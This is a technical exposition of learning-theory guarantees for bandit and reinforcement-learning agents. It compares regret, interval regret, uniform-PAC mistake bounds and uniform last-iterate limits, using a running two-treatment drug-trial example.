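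Boone and Gaujal prove three guarantees for KLUCRL with the new rule. In the table, which omits constant factors, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the *diameter*, the expected time to get between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for the trip.

| What the guarantee limits | Condition on f | New rule | Doubling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
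| Expected regret after T steps, worst case over tasks | f(t) at least of order 1/√t | DS√(AT ln T) | DS√(AT ln T) |
| Expected regret after T steps on a given task | f(t) above zero | ln T · ln ln T | ln T |
| Regret of exploration over w steps | f(t) of smaller order than 1/ln t | ln w | w |

The choice √(ln t / t) meets all three conditions. Shortening the bad phases therefore adds at most a factor of ln ln T to one of the regret bounds.

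All three results assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. For the second and third, every reward must also be uncertain, and the agent must know in advance which transitions are possible, unless every action can lead from every state to every other in one step. Small changes to the rewards must not alter which actions are optimal, a condition that almost all tasks meet. Finally, the task must require the agent to explore forever. Some tasks don't, and the regret of exploration may then be undefined because the agent leaves the optimal policy only finitely often.

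In a first simulation, Boone and Gaujal compared KLUCRL with UCRL2 and UCRL2B, two similar algorithms with different confidence regions. They ran each algorithm 100 times, each time on a new random task with five states and two actions. KLUCRL had the lowest average regret, which is one reason they focus on it.

They then tested all three algorithms under both rules. On a fixed random task of the same size, the new rule gave every algorithm lower regret, averaged over 256 runs. Bad periods were also much shorter in the individual runs they plotted. On another small task, the new rule made the regret of UCRL2 and UCRL2B vary less from run to run.

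The experiment on the regret of exploration used a three-state version of RiverSwim, a standard task that is hard to explore. Each run lasted a million steps. The score was the largest average total loss over a window of steps after a switch to a worse policy, counting only switches from step 100,000 on. Under the doubling rule, this loss grew in proportion to the window's length, as the theory predicts. Under the new rule, it grew more slowly.

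One of the plotted KLUCRL runs still had a long bad period under the new rule. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits only the average length of such periods. The theorem is also asymptotic, so the evidence for ordinary run lengths comes from these simulations. In 2023, Boone knew of no results on sliding regret for Markov decision processes.

### When the best action can change

All the measures so far assume that the arms stay the same. If B became the better treatment halfway through the trial, perhaps because an infection had grown resistant to A, comparing the agent with the best single treatment over the whole run would be misleading. For such cases, Hazan and Seshadhri (2009), in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, proposed *adaptive regret*, the largest regret over any interval of the run, measured against the best fixed action for that interval.

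Their example shows how badly ordinary regret can fail to reveal a long run of bad rounds. A learner predicts a number between −1 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance from a target, which is 1 in the first half of the run and −1 in the second. The learner always predicts the average of the past targets, a method whose regret over T rounds is of order ln T. After a million rounds its prediction has fallen only to 0, and its loss over the second half is about 1,000,000 more than if it had predicted −1 throughout that half. Yet its regret over the whole run is close to zero, because the best fixed prediction, 0, also has a total loss of about 1,000,000.

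Hazan and Seshadhri's remedy runs many copies of a learner, each starting in a different round and ignoring earlier data, and shifts weight towards the copies that predict well. It needs only about ln T copies at a time. For squared error and similarly curved losses, its adaptive regret is of order (ln T)².

For many other problems, the best possible adaptive regret is of order √T. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out that such a bound is meaningless for intervals of up to about √T rounds. In a run of a million rounds, the agent could play as badly as possible for a thousand rounds in a row without violating the bound.

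Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, 2015) therefore require a bound that depends on the length of the interval. They call this measure *strongly adaptive regret*; newer papers such as *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret* (2026) call it *interval regret*. If the limit 10√L held for every interval of L rounds, a stretch with a gap of 0.2 could last at most 2,500 rounds, no matter how late it started.

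Daniely and colleagues show how to convert an ordinary algorithm into one that meets such a requirement. If the original has regret at most C·T^α, the converted version has regret at most

(4 / (2^α − 1)) · C·|I|^α + 40 log₂(s + 1) · √|I|

on every interval I, where |I| is the interval's length and s its last round. The construction again runs copies of the original algorithm, this time on intervals whose lengths are powers of two. The growth rate is nearly optimal but the constants are large. At round 1,000,000, the second term alone exceeds |I|, the most the agent could possibly lose, unless the interval is longer than about 635,000 rounds. The theorem thus shows that good performance on every interval is achievable in principle, but its stated bound is of little use for a run of this length.

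Low interval regret does not guarantee that an agent tracks a moving target well. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) construct cases where an agent has optimal interval regret but not optimal *dynamic regret*, which measures the agent against a changing sequence of actions over the whole run. Many researchers had expected the first to imply the second. If the target moves a total distance τ over T rounds, an agent with optimal interval regret can have dynamic regret of order τ^(2/5)·T^(3/5), while the best achievable is of order √(τT). For τ = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 4,000 against 1,000.

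### Why bandits cannot have a bound on every interval

These positive results assume that the agent learns enough after each round to judge the actions it did not take. A bandit agent does not, and Daniely and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee much better than constant regret per round on every interval. Specifically, no algorithm can keep its regret on every interval I to order |I|^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, even with extra factors of ln T.

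In the running example, UCB gives B to about 690 of the first million patients. If we divide the million into 1,380 blocks of about 725 patients, the blocks average 0.5 B patients each. At least one block must therefore have an expected number of B patients no higher than 0.5, so there is at least an even chance that nobody in that block gets B. If B became far better than A for exactly those patients, then with probability at least one half the agent would treat them all with A and never discover the change. An algorithm with lower total regret tests B less often, so such a change can go unnoticed over longer blocks.

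Observing a second arm in every round removes the obstacle. *Adaptive Regret for Bandits Made Possible* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that pulls one arm and observes the loss of another without incurring it. Its expected regret on every interval I is of order √(n|I|) for n arms, up to logarithmic factors. Lu and colleagues intend it for problems such as tuning a machine-learning model, where a researcher can spend extra compute to evaluate a second configuration. In a drug trial, the second observation would be how the same patient would have responded to the other treatment, which nobody can observe.

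An agent that gets only one observation per round can still have guarantees for some intervals. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (2026) proves a bound for each period that begins when the algorithm discards its data and restarts. The bound grows with the randomness of the rewards and with how much the arms change during the period. It applies to the period as a whole, so a long period can still contain a cluster of bad rounds without violating it.

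## Limiting the number of mistakes: PAC and uniform-PAC bounds

Another way to measure an agent's performance is to count its bad rounds instead of adding up its losses. For a given tolerance ε, a round is a mistake if the gap of the policy in use exceeds ε. The *mistake count*, N_ε, is the number of mistakes over an unlimited run. An agent makes no further mistakes once its policy settles within ε of the best, so N_ε can stay finite even though regret bounds have to keep growing.

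*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade, 2003) defined this count and called it the "sample complexity of exploration". The agent learns in a single uninterrupted run, and the count is the number of steps at which its expected future reward is more than ε below the best possible. Kakade proved that an algorithm can keep this number below a fixed polynomial in the size of the task, however long it runs.

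A *PAC bound* (for "probably approximately correct") turns the count into a guarantee. For one chosen ε and δ, it requires

P( N_ε > F(1/ε, ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ δ,

where F is a polynomial that may also depend on the size of the task. The name comes from Leslie Valiant's theory of classification, but the meaning has shifted. In Valiant's version, as Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, point out, the learner makes all its mistakes in a training phase and then delivers a good answer. An agent that acts while it learns may make them at any time. Some papers on reinforcement learning still use "PAC" in the older sense, for the number of episodes an agent needs before it can return one ε-optimal policy.

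Kakade's count compares the agent with the best possible behaviour from its current state, so in tasks without resets it leaves out the lasting effects of earlier mistakes. A robot that has fallen down a stairwell, for example, makes no further mistakes if it acts as well as possible from where it landed. Episodic tasks avoid this problem because every round starts afresh.

### Good enough for ever

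A PAC bound does not limit gaps below ε. Dann and colleagues observe that an agent can satisfy such a bound while being more than ε/2 worse than optimal in every round. In the running example, an agent that chooses between A and B by tossing a coin has a policy gap of 0.1. With ε = 0.1, its mistake count is zero even though half of the million patients get the worse treatment.

Many PAC algorithms behave like this because they are designed to stop learning once they are good enough. R-MAX, one of the two algorithms that Strehl and colleagues analyse, treats every action in every state as excellent until it has tried that action there m times, with m chosen to suit ε, and it uses only those first m observations. If two treatments differ by less than ε and the worse one happens to look better over its first m patients, R-MAX prescribes it for ever. The other algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, also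 makes only finitely many updates.

Theorists are still proving bounds for a single ε. *EUBRL* (2025) presents a Bayesian algorithm that explores where its knowledge is poor. The paper bounds the number of episodes that are not ε-optimal, but its proof sets one of the algorithm's parameters in proportion to the chosen ε.

### From a PAC bound to a regret bound

Suppose the PAC bound is C/ε² and the largest possible gap is g. The worst agent that satisfies it has a gap of g for C/ε² rounds and a gap of exactly ε ever after. Its regret after T rounds is

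R(T) = gC/ε² + (T − C/ε²)·ε.

For a fixed ε, the regret allowed under a PAC bound grows in proportion to T, so the bound does not imply that average regret shrinks to zero. Dann and colleagues prove this for every choice of ε, δ and F.

If the horizon T is known in advance, the designer can choose ε to suit it. A small ε permits too many large losses, but with a large ε the small losses, which never stop, add up to too much. The table shows this tradeoff for a million patients, with C = 25 and g = 0.2.

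| ε | Mistakes permitted | Cures lost in mistakes | Cures lost in all other rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 51,500 |
| 0.02 | 62,500 | 12,500 | 18,750 | 31,250 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 7,500 | 57,500 |

The two main terms, gC/ε² and Tε, balance when ε is of order T^(-1/3). Both are then of order T^(2/3), and so is the best regret bound that follows from a PAC bound of this form. With eight million patients, the best ε is about 0.01 and the bound permits a loss of about 127,500 cures, four times as many as before. A √T bound would grow by a factor of only 2.8. So even with the best ε, a PAC bound gives a much weaker regret bound than ordinary regret-minimising algorithms achieve.

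### Counting at every tolerance at once

Both problems come from fixing ε. Dann and colleagues therefore proposed *uniform-PAC*, which requires a single run to meet the limit for every tolerance together:

P( there is an ε > 0 with N_ε > F(1/ε, ln(1/δ)) ) ≤ δ.

An agent whose gap stays at 0.01 forever now fails, because it makes infinitely many mistakes at ε = 0.005. In every run where the guarantee holds, only finitely many rounds have a gap above any given ε > 0, so the gap converges to zero.

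A regret bound follows as well. A gap of 0.2 exceeds every tolerance from 0 up to 0.2, so the size of a gap equals the length of the range of tolerances it exceeds. Adding this up over the first T rounds gives

R(T) = ∫₀^g (number of the first T rounds with gap above ε) dε.

The number inside the integral is at most T, and under the guarantee it is also at most the mistake bound. With a bound of 25/ε² and g = 0.2, the two limits cross at ε = 5/√T. Below that point T is the smaller, and above it 25/ε² is. For any T of at least 625,

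R(T) ≤ T · 5/√T + ∫ from 5/√T to 0.2 of 25/ε² dε = 5√T + (5√T − 125) = 10√T − 125.

A uniform-PAC bound of 25/ε² thus implies the regret bound 10√T used in the running example. In general, a bound of C/ε² gives regret of at most 2√(CT). *Expected Sample Complexity in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sukenik and Merlis, 2026) proves the same formula for expected mistake counts and shows that a count of C/ε gives regret of order C ln T. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) states the integral for an arbitrary mistake bound.

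For a given algorithm, the link between the two kinds of guarantee holds in only one direction, though Steier calls it bidirectional. Low regret does not ensure a finite number of mistakes, since the agent that errs on a schedule has low regret but makes infinitely many. He, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, note that researchers can convert a low-regret algorithm into a PAC one, but the result is a new algorithm.

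The mistake bound is far stricter than the regret bound it implies. If the agent never randomises, every patient on B is a mistake for every ε below 0.2, so at most 25/0.2² = 625 patients can receive B, however long the run lasts. The agent therefore loses at most 125 cures, whereas the regret bound of 10√T allows a loss of 10,000 by round 1,000,000. The √T growth is needed only for problems with much smaller gaps, or for agents whose randomised rules have small gaps in many rounds.

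A uniform-PAC agent can stop using B, the worse arm, because its guarantee is allowed to fail in a fraction δ of runs. An agent with low expected regret on every problem has to keep returning to B.

### Confidence intervals for an endless run

Dann and colleagues knew of no existing algorithm with a uniform-PAC guarantee, and they traced the failures to confidence intervals.

PAC algorithms use intervals that hold for finitely many observations, which is enough for an agent that stops learning. Removing the stopping rule doesn't make those intervals valid forever. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n observations repeatedly strays from the true mean by an amount of order √(ln ln n / n). That amount shrinks more slowly than a constant over √n, so any interval that shrinks at that faster rate will miss the true mean infinitely often in an endless run.

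Regret-minimising algorithms have the opposite problem. Their intervals hold in every round, but the width is of order √(ln T / n), where n is the number of observations of an action and T is the number of rounds so far. If the agent stops trying a bad action, n stays fixed while ln T grows, so the interval widens without limit. Eventually its upper end exceeds that of the best action's interval, and the agent tries the bad action again. This is why UCB returns to treatment B. He et al. find the same fault in OFUL, a leading algorithm for bandits with linear rewards.

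A uniform-PAC algorithm needs confidence intervals whose width depends only on n, the number of observations. A simple way to get them is to allow the interval after n observations a failure probability proportional to δ/n². The sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, so the total chance of failure stays below δ even though there are infinitely many intervals. The width is then of order √(ln n / n), which Dann and colleagues say is already enough for a uniform-PAC guarantee. They use a narrower interval, based on the law of the iterated logarithm, whose width is of order √(ln ln n / n). No interval that holds for all n can shrink at a faster rate. The narrower interval speeds up learning, but both intervals end the retrials because their widths depend on n instead of T.

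### UBEV

UBEV, the algorithm that Dann and colleagues built on these intervals, is an optimistic algorithm for episodic tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. For an action it has tried n times in a given state at a given step, the half-width is

φ(n) = √( (2 ln ln n + ln(18SAH/δ)) / n ),

with ln ln n replaced by zero for very small n. Before each episode, UBEV works backwards from the last step. It scores each action by adding two optimistic estimates:

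- the average reward seen so far plus φ, capped at 1;
- the average optimistic value of the states that followed, plus φ times the number of steps remaining, capped at the highest value any next state could have.

UBEV follows the highest-scoring actions for one episode, then updates its counts and plans again. Its mistake bound is smaller by a factor of S because it applies the interval to the value of the next state instead of to each transition probability separately.

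For the two treatments and δ = 0.01, the formula becomes φ(n) = √((2 ln ln n + 8.2)/n). As long as the intervals hold, A's score never falls below 0.7 and B's never exceeds 0.5 + 2φ(n). The agent can therefore choose B only while φ(n) is at least 0.1, which stops being true after about 1,200 patients have received B. This limit does not depend on how many patients have arrived. UCB would have given B to only about 690 of the first million patients, but that number keeps rising as more arrive.

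For the general task, Dann and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ε together, UBEV's mistake count is at most of order

(SAH⁴/ε²) · min(1 + εS²A, S),

up to logarithmic factors. When ε is below 1/(S²A) this is simply SAH⁴/ε². No algorithm can have a PAC bound better than order SAH³/ε² for small ε, so UBEV is within a factor of H of the best possible. The corresponding regret bound is of order H²(√(SAT) + S³A²), again with logarithmic factors.

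Later work removed the extra factor of H for weaker guarantees. *Policy Certificates* (2018) gives an algorithm whose PAC bound is optimal up to lower-order terms. The algorithm also outputs a bound on its own gap in each episode, so a user can step in when that bound is too high. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to return a single ε-optimal policy, and that this number cannot be improved, up to logarithmic factors.

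Dann and colleagues tested UBEV on random tasks with 5, 50 and 200 states, three actions and ten steps, over 10 million episodes. UBEV learned much faster than the regret-minimising algorithm UCBVI, in a version that differed from UBEV essentially only in having ln T in its intervals. The experimenters had to shorten the waiting periods of three PAC algorithms, by a factor of 1,000 for MoRMax and Delayed Q-learning and by a factor of a million for UCFH, because otherwise these algorithms would not have changed their policy once in 10 million episodes, even with five states. The plots show one run per task, but repeats with other random seeds looked similar.

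The experiment provides evidence about learning speed, but the mistake bound is too loose to test at this scale. For five states and ε = 0.1, the expression above gives 75 million episodes before any constants or logarithms, more than seven times the length of the run.

### Tasks too large to list

UBEV keeps a separate count for every state, which is impossible when there are too many states to visit. The usual solution is to describe each situation by d numerical features and assume that rewards or values are a simple function of them. Each observation then gives information about every action, so actions no longer have separate counts n, and the ln T returns.

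Jiafan He and colleagues obtained a uniform-PAC bound for linear functions by sorting past observations into levels. An observation goes into the first level l whose data still leave an uncertainty above 2^(−l) about the chosen action. Each addition reduces the uncertainty at its level, so every level fills up after finitely many observations. The agent computes an optimistic estimate from each level and uses the lowest. Because each estimate relies on a limited amount of data, its confidence interval doesn't have to widen as the run goes on.

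*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) extended the idea to nonlinear functions. The *eluder dimension*, d_E in the table below, measures how long a sequence of inputs can be when the function's values at earlier inputs do not determine its value at the next one. A second quantity, d_K, measures how many substantially different functions are possible. The algorithms must search for the most optimistic function that fits the data, and Wu and colleagues warn that this may be hard to compute outside the linear case.

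The most recent addition, *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026), assumes that the expected future reward of an action is linear in the features for every policy. Earlier algorithms for this setting needed either a simulator or computations that are infeasible in general. This algorithm fixes its action in a state once the data cover that state well enough, so the rewards it records afterwards still reflect the policy it is following. To get a uniform-PAC bound, it does this at increasingly fine accuracy levels.

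| Algorithm | Tasks covered | Mistake bound for all ε, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| UBEV | Finitely many states | SAH⁴/ε² for small ε |
| UPAC-OFUL (He and colleagues) | Bandits with linear rewards | d²/ε² |
| FLUTE (He and colleagues) | Episodic tasks with linear rewards and transitions | d³H⁵/ε² |
| F-UPAC-OFUL (Wu and colleagues) | Bandits with nonlinear rewards | d_K·d_E/ε² |
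| F-UPAC-VTR (Wu and colleagues) | Episodic tasks with transitions from a known family | H³·d_K·d_E/ε² |
| Frozen Policy Iteration (Ke and colleagues) | Linear action values, deterministic transitions | d²H⁶/ε² |

The version of Frozen Policy Iteration for a single ε has a bound of d²H⁴/ε², and the uniform guarantee, which covers every ε, multiplies that bound by H². Ke and colleagues ran only the single-ε version, on two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and an inverted pendulum, and freezing improved performance on both. Their proof allows random rewards and starting states but assumes that each action in a given state leads to one fixed next state. Whether the method extends to random transitions is an open question.

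*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) covers tasks where the policy must also satisfy constraints. In an experiment on a small task, the standard methods oscillated and violated the constraints, while the paper's algorithm converged. Steier lists as an open problem uniform-PAC guarantees for the flexible function classes closest to modern neural networks, under conditions that can be checked from data.

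### 625 bad rounds without a date

A uniform-PAC bound limits an agent's severe errors much more tightly than a regret bound does. Suppose a third treatment cures nobody and has a gap of 0.7. Under the regret bound 10√T, the agent could give it to about 14,300 of the first million patients, while a mistake bound of 25/ε² limits this to 51, however many patients the agent treats.

The bound still does not restrict when mistakes happen, because reordering the rounds of a run leaves the mistake count at every ε unchanged. An agent can treat a million patients perfectly, give B to the next 625 in a row, and then return to A for good. Its mistake count is 625 for every ε below 0.2 and zero for every larger ε, so it meets the bound of 25/ε² throughout. The million perfect rounds do not reduce the number of mistakes allowed afterwards, though 625 is far fewer than the 51,300 consecutive patients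 that 10√T would permit at the same point.

An agent that randomises can do more harm. For 250,000 rounds starting at round 1,000,001, it could give each patient B with probability 0.05, which makes the policy gap 0.01. About 12,500 of those patients would get the worse treatment.

Strehl and colleagues say that their definition does not limit when an agent acts badly, or how badly it acts in those rounds. The uniform version addresses how badly the agent acts, but not when. Sukenik and Merlis note that it still lets an agent play the worst arm for a very long, though finite, time. Convergence doesn't determine when large mistakes stop either, since a sequence of gaps can tend to zero and still contain a gap of 0.7 at any particular round. The bound does not prevent the agent from giving the next patient the treatment that cures nobody, however many outcomes it has recorded.

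## Requiring a limit on the gap at every round

To control when mistakes happen, and not only how many there are, the limit on the gap has to depend on the round number. Liu and colleagues proposed a guarantee of this kind in 2024 and called it the *uniform last-iterate* (ULI) guarantee. It requires

P( Δ_t ≤ F(δ, t) for every round t ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where Δ_t is the gap in round t. In at least a fraction 1 − δ of runs, the gap stays within the limit in every round, from the first onwards. "Last iterate" is a term from optimisation for the newest result of a repeated calculation, which here means the policy in use. "Uniform" means that a single probability covers all rounds together.

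The limit F has the form

F(δ, t) = c · (ln t)^a / t^κ,

where a and κ are at least zero. The factor c may depend on the number of arms and on ln(1/δ), but not on the gaps, which the agent does not know. The exponent κ sets how fast the limit falls. Since the definition allows κ = 0, every bandit algorithm technically satisfies it: no gap can exceed 1, and F = 1 is an admissible limit. So the label "ULI" means little without the value of κ.

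Hait and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues with the first explicit study of limits on the gap at every round for bandits. They add that an algorithm published in 2022 had already met such a limit, although its designers were working on a different problem.

### Why the limit cannot fall faster than 1/√t

Suppose two treatments each cure about half of all patients, and an agent has given each to 5,000 people. The difference between the two observed cure rates has a standard deviation of about 0.01. If the true difference is also 0.01, the worse treatment will have the higher observed cure rate in about 16 runs out of 100. Any other split of the 10,000 patients would make the comparison less accurate. The agent therefore cannot be 99 per cent sure of avoiding a gap of 0.01 in the next round. With a hundred times as many patients, the same problem arises for a difference of 0.001. The smallest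 gap that an agent can reliably exclude after t patients thus shrinks like 1/√t.

Liu and colleagues prove this limit by contradiction, using total regret. Suppose an algorithm kept its gap below c/t^0.6 on every bandit problem. Adding up the limits over T rounds gives a regret of at most

c · (1 + 1/2^0.6 + … + 1/T^0.6) ≤ 2.5c · T^0.4.

But for every algorithm there is a bandit problem on which regret reaches the order of √T with probability greater than δ, if δ is small. This contradicts the T^0.4 bound once T is large enough, because T^0.4 grows more slowly than √T. The same argument rules out any limit of order 1/t^α with α above 1/2. Liu and colleagues therefore call a ULI guarantee *near-optimal* if its limit is of order 1/√t, up to logarithmic factors. Several elimination algorithms have near-optimal guarantees.

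This result is about limits that hold on every bandit problem. On a single fixed problem the gap can fall faster. Zhan, Han and Zhang (2025), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, study a randomised algorithm called 1/2-Tsallis-INF, which has optimal regret both when rewards are random and when an adversary chooses them. Its regret was already known to grow like ln T. That is what a gap of order 1/t would add up to, but a total does not limit single rounds, so Zhan and colleagues prove separately that the expected gap in round t is at most of order

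d⁵ · ln⁴(2d) / (Δ⁸ · t)

for d arms whose smallest positive gap is Δ.

With two treatments and a gap of 0.2, the factor multiplying 1/t is about 46 million times a further constant. If that constant were 1, the bound would not fall below 0.2 until about 230 million patients had been treated. The bound is also an average over runs, and it does not mean that the agent ever stops giving B. Thompson sampling keeps returning to the worse treatment even though its chance of choosing it also falls roughly like 1/t.

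### From a per-round limit to a mistake count and a regret bound

Liu and colleagues prove that a ULI guarantee implies both a uniform-PAC bound and a regret bound. The derivation is short when the limit is C/√t. In a run where the guarantee holds, Δ_t ≤ C/√t in every round.

For any tolerance ε, the gap can exceed ε only while C/√t > ε, so every mistake happens before round C²/ε². There are therefore at most C²/ε² mistakes. This bound holds for every tolerance at once, as uniform-PAC requires.

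To bound the regret, add up the limits:

R(T) ≤ C · (1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T) ≤ C · ∫₀^T dt/√t = 2C√T.

This holds for every T, so it is an anytime bound.

Suppose the smallest positive gap of any arm is g, and the guarantee covers the arm the agent actually pulls. After round C²/g², C/√t is below g, so only a gap of zero satisfies the limit and the agent must pull a best arm every time. Its regret then stops growing, and the total never exceeds 2C · √(C²/g²) = 2C²/g. As with uniform-PAC, this is possible only because the guarantee may fail in a fraction δ of runs, and for the same reason it provides no useful bound on expected regret.

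Logarithmic factors in the limit complicate the algebra by putting t on both sides of the inequality, but they add only logarithmic factors to the results. The exponent matters much more. A limit of C/t^κ allows (C/ε)^(1/κ) mistakes and a regret of C · T^(1−κ)/(1 − κ). With C = 5 and κ = 1/4, an arm with a gap of 0.2 could remain in use until round 390,625.

### The running example

With C = 5, the limit is 5/√t, which implies a mistake bound of 25/ε² and a regret bound of 10√T. These are the bounds used for the running example so far. Treatment B has a gap of 0.2, and the limit falls to 0.2 at round 625, so from round 626 onwards no patient can receive B in any run where the guarantee holds.

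The table compares the three guarantees for an agent that does not randomise.

| Guarantee | Most patients on B in the first million | Last round in which B is possible | Longest run of B after a million perfect rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret at most 10√T | 50,000 | No limit | 51,300 |
| At most 25/ε² mistakes for every ε | 625 | No limit | 625 |
| Gap at most 5/√t in round t | 625 | 625 | 0 |

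The uniform-PAC bound and the per-round limit allow the same number of patients on B, but the per-round limit confines them to the first 625 rounds, when the agent has little data.

The cut-off depends on the treatment's gap. A treatment that cures nobody has a gap of 0.7, and the limit excludes it after round 51. A treatment that cures 69 per cent of patients, against 70 per cent for the best one, remains possible until round 250,000. The hospital does not know these gaps, so it cannot calculate the cut-offs. But it does know the limit itself: at most 0.05 in round 10,000 and at most 0.005 in round 1,000,000, whatever the cure rates are. (Proven limits have larger constants than this example, so their cut-offs come later.)

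All of this assumes that the guarantee covers the treatment the patient receives. Sukenik and Merlis restate ULI for the policy gap, the gap of the agent's randomised rule, and observe that a limit on the policy gap still implies a uniform-PAC bound. However, there is no longer a round after which B is impossible. An agent that gives B with probability p has a policy gap of 0.2p, so a limit of 5/√t allows any p up to 25/√t, which is 25 per cent in round 10,000 and 2.5 per cent in round 1,000,000. An agent that always uses the highest probability allowed would give B to about 49,400 of the first million patients, nearly as many as the regret bound permits.

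### Why totals and counts do not imply a per-round limit

The implications do not run the other way, because neither total regret nor a mistake count depends on the order of the rounds.

A mistake bound of 25/ε² rules out even a single mistake only when 25/ε² is less than 1, which means ε is above 5. The per-round limit it implies is therefore 5, which has no effect in a bandit because the gap cannot exceed 1. The regret bound 10√T does not restrict the gap in a given round either, since it allows a gap of 1 in any single round if the earlier gaps were small enough.

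The uniform-PAC bound falls short of a per-round limit only because it doesn't constrain the order of the gaps. Suppose an agent's gap never increased from one round to the next. If the gap in round t exceeded ε, the gap in every earlier round would have too, so the agent would have made at least t mistakes. The mistake bound then gives t ≤ 25/ε², so the gap in round t could be at most 5/√t. For such an agent, the uniform-PAC bound and the per-round limit would be equivalent.

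Real algorithms do not behave like this. One example is lil'UCB, an optimistic algorithm whose confidence intervals, like UBEV's, do not depend on the round number. Liu and colleagues note that it has a near-optimal uniform-PAC bound. They also prove that, given two arms with fixed rewards that differ by a small amount Δ, it still pulls the worse arm in some round as late as order 1/Δ⁴. A near-optimal ULI guarantee would rule out pulling that arm after about 1/Δ² rounds, up to logarithmic factors. For Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, these round numbers are 100 million and 10,000. Near-optimal ULI is therefore strictly stronger than near-optimal uniform-PAC.

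### The limit falls, but the policy can still get worse

Liu and colleagues want treatment to improve as trial data accumulate, but their guarantee is weaker. The limit on the gap falls over time, and the agent's policy may get worse as long as the gap stays below that limit.

Suppose a third treatment has a gap of 0.04. The limit 5/√t permits it through round 15,625. An agent could give the best treatment to its first 10,000 patients and then switch to the third treatment for the next 5,625. The later patients would do worse, on average, than the earlier ones, and the agent would still meet the limit in every round.

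The limit is also too loose to be useful early on. During the first 25 rounds, 5/√t is at least 1, so it excludes nothing on any bandit problem. In the running example it excludes nothing until round 626, so an agent could give A to the first 600 patients and B to the next 25. A limit with logarithmic factors, of the form (ln t)^a / t^κ, rises until t reaches e^(a/κ) and only then starts to fall. For (ln t)²/√t, this happens near round 55.

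Bounds and behaviour can differ in a similar way in supervised learning, where a program learns to predict from labelled examples. The *risk* of a predictor is its expected loss on a new example. Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, points out that the usual bounds on excess risk fall as examples accumulate, but the risk itself may not. In one case from earlier research, a standard method fits a line to data with only two possible points, and its risk keeps oscillating however many examples it has.

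Mhammedi requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk never rises after a certain number of examples. The method can be added to any learning algorithm. It replaces the current predictor only when the data show, with enough confidence, that the new one is better, and it learns at essentially the same rate as the original algorithm.

A bandit agent cannot copy this method directly, because it learns about B only by giving B to someone, whereas labelled examples keep arriving whichever predictor is in use. If the agent started with A and waited for proof that B was better before trying it, it would never get any. But trying B even once would raise the gap from 0 to 0.2.

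It is also not enough that an agent never gets worse. An agent that gives everyone B meets that condition, but its gap stays at 0.2 forever. Mhammedi makes the same point about a predictor that ignores the data and therefore also requires the risk to approach the best achievable value.

### Why a good final round is not enough

A ULI guarantee limits the gap at every round, which is much harder than limiting it only at the final round. An agent that knows it will treat exactly a million patients could toss a coin for each of the first 999,999 and give the last one whichever treatment has the better record. The gap in the final round would almost certainly be zero, but about 500,000 people would have received B.

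Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe this loophole for two-player games in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*. Both players can run any low-regret algorithm for T − 1 rounds, then each play the average of their past strategies in round T. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, these averages are close to a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. The final round is therefore good whatever happened in the earlier ones.

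A bandit agent can use the same trick by drawing its final policy at random from its record. In a game, however, the average can be good even if every round was bad, whereas a good average in a bandit means that most rounds were good. For example, players of rock-paper-scissors might cycle from mostly rock to mostly paper to mostly scissors, and average out to an equal mix that no opponent can exploit. But an opponent who knew a player's current strategy could exploit it at any moment. Cai and colleagues note that many standard algorithms cycle in this way, or even behave chaotically, in simple zero-sum games.

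Some methods for games have a less obvious version of the same problem. They add a penalty that keeps the strategies stable, and set its strength according to the planned number of rounds, T. When each player can see how well every action would have done, the final strategies come within about (ln T)/T of equilibrium, but this guarantee covers only round T. Weakening the penalty gradually gives a guarantee at every round t, but only of order t^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. After a million rounds, ignoring constants and those factors, the fixed-horizon guarantee is about 0.00001 and the guarantee for every round is about 0.03. Cai and colleagues avoid this loss with a different method, which achieves order 1/t at every round t.

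Restarting with ever longer horizons, known as the doubling trick, does not obviously solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues found an error in an earlier proof that used it, where the claimed rate holds only in some rounds. The regret bound of 2C√T also requires a limit on the gap at every round, because it is derived by adding those limits together.

### Last-iterate convergence in optimisation

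In optimisation, *last-iterate convergence* means that the newest result of a calculation approaches the best solution. Other guarantees apply to the average of all the results so far, or to the best of them. The problem, such as a function to minimise, is usually known in advance. Research of this kind on Markov decision processes with constraints, discussed by Liu and colleagues, often assumes that the value functions are known. Nobody has to act on the intermediate results of such a calculation, so they have no consequences.

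An agent in a drug trial, by contrast, has to learn the cure rates from its patients, which limits how fast it can converge. According to Hait and colleagues, players in a zero-sum game who observe exact information about every action can come within order 1/t of equilibrium in round t. Players who see only a noisy result for the action they chose cannot do better than order 1/√t, even for the average of their strategies.

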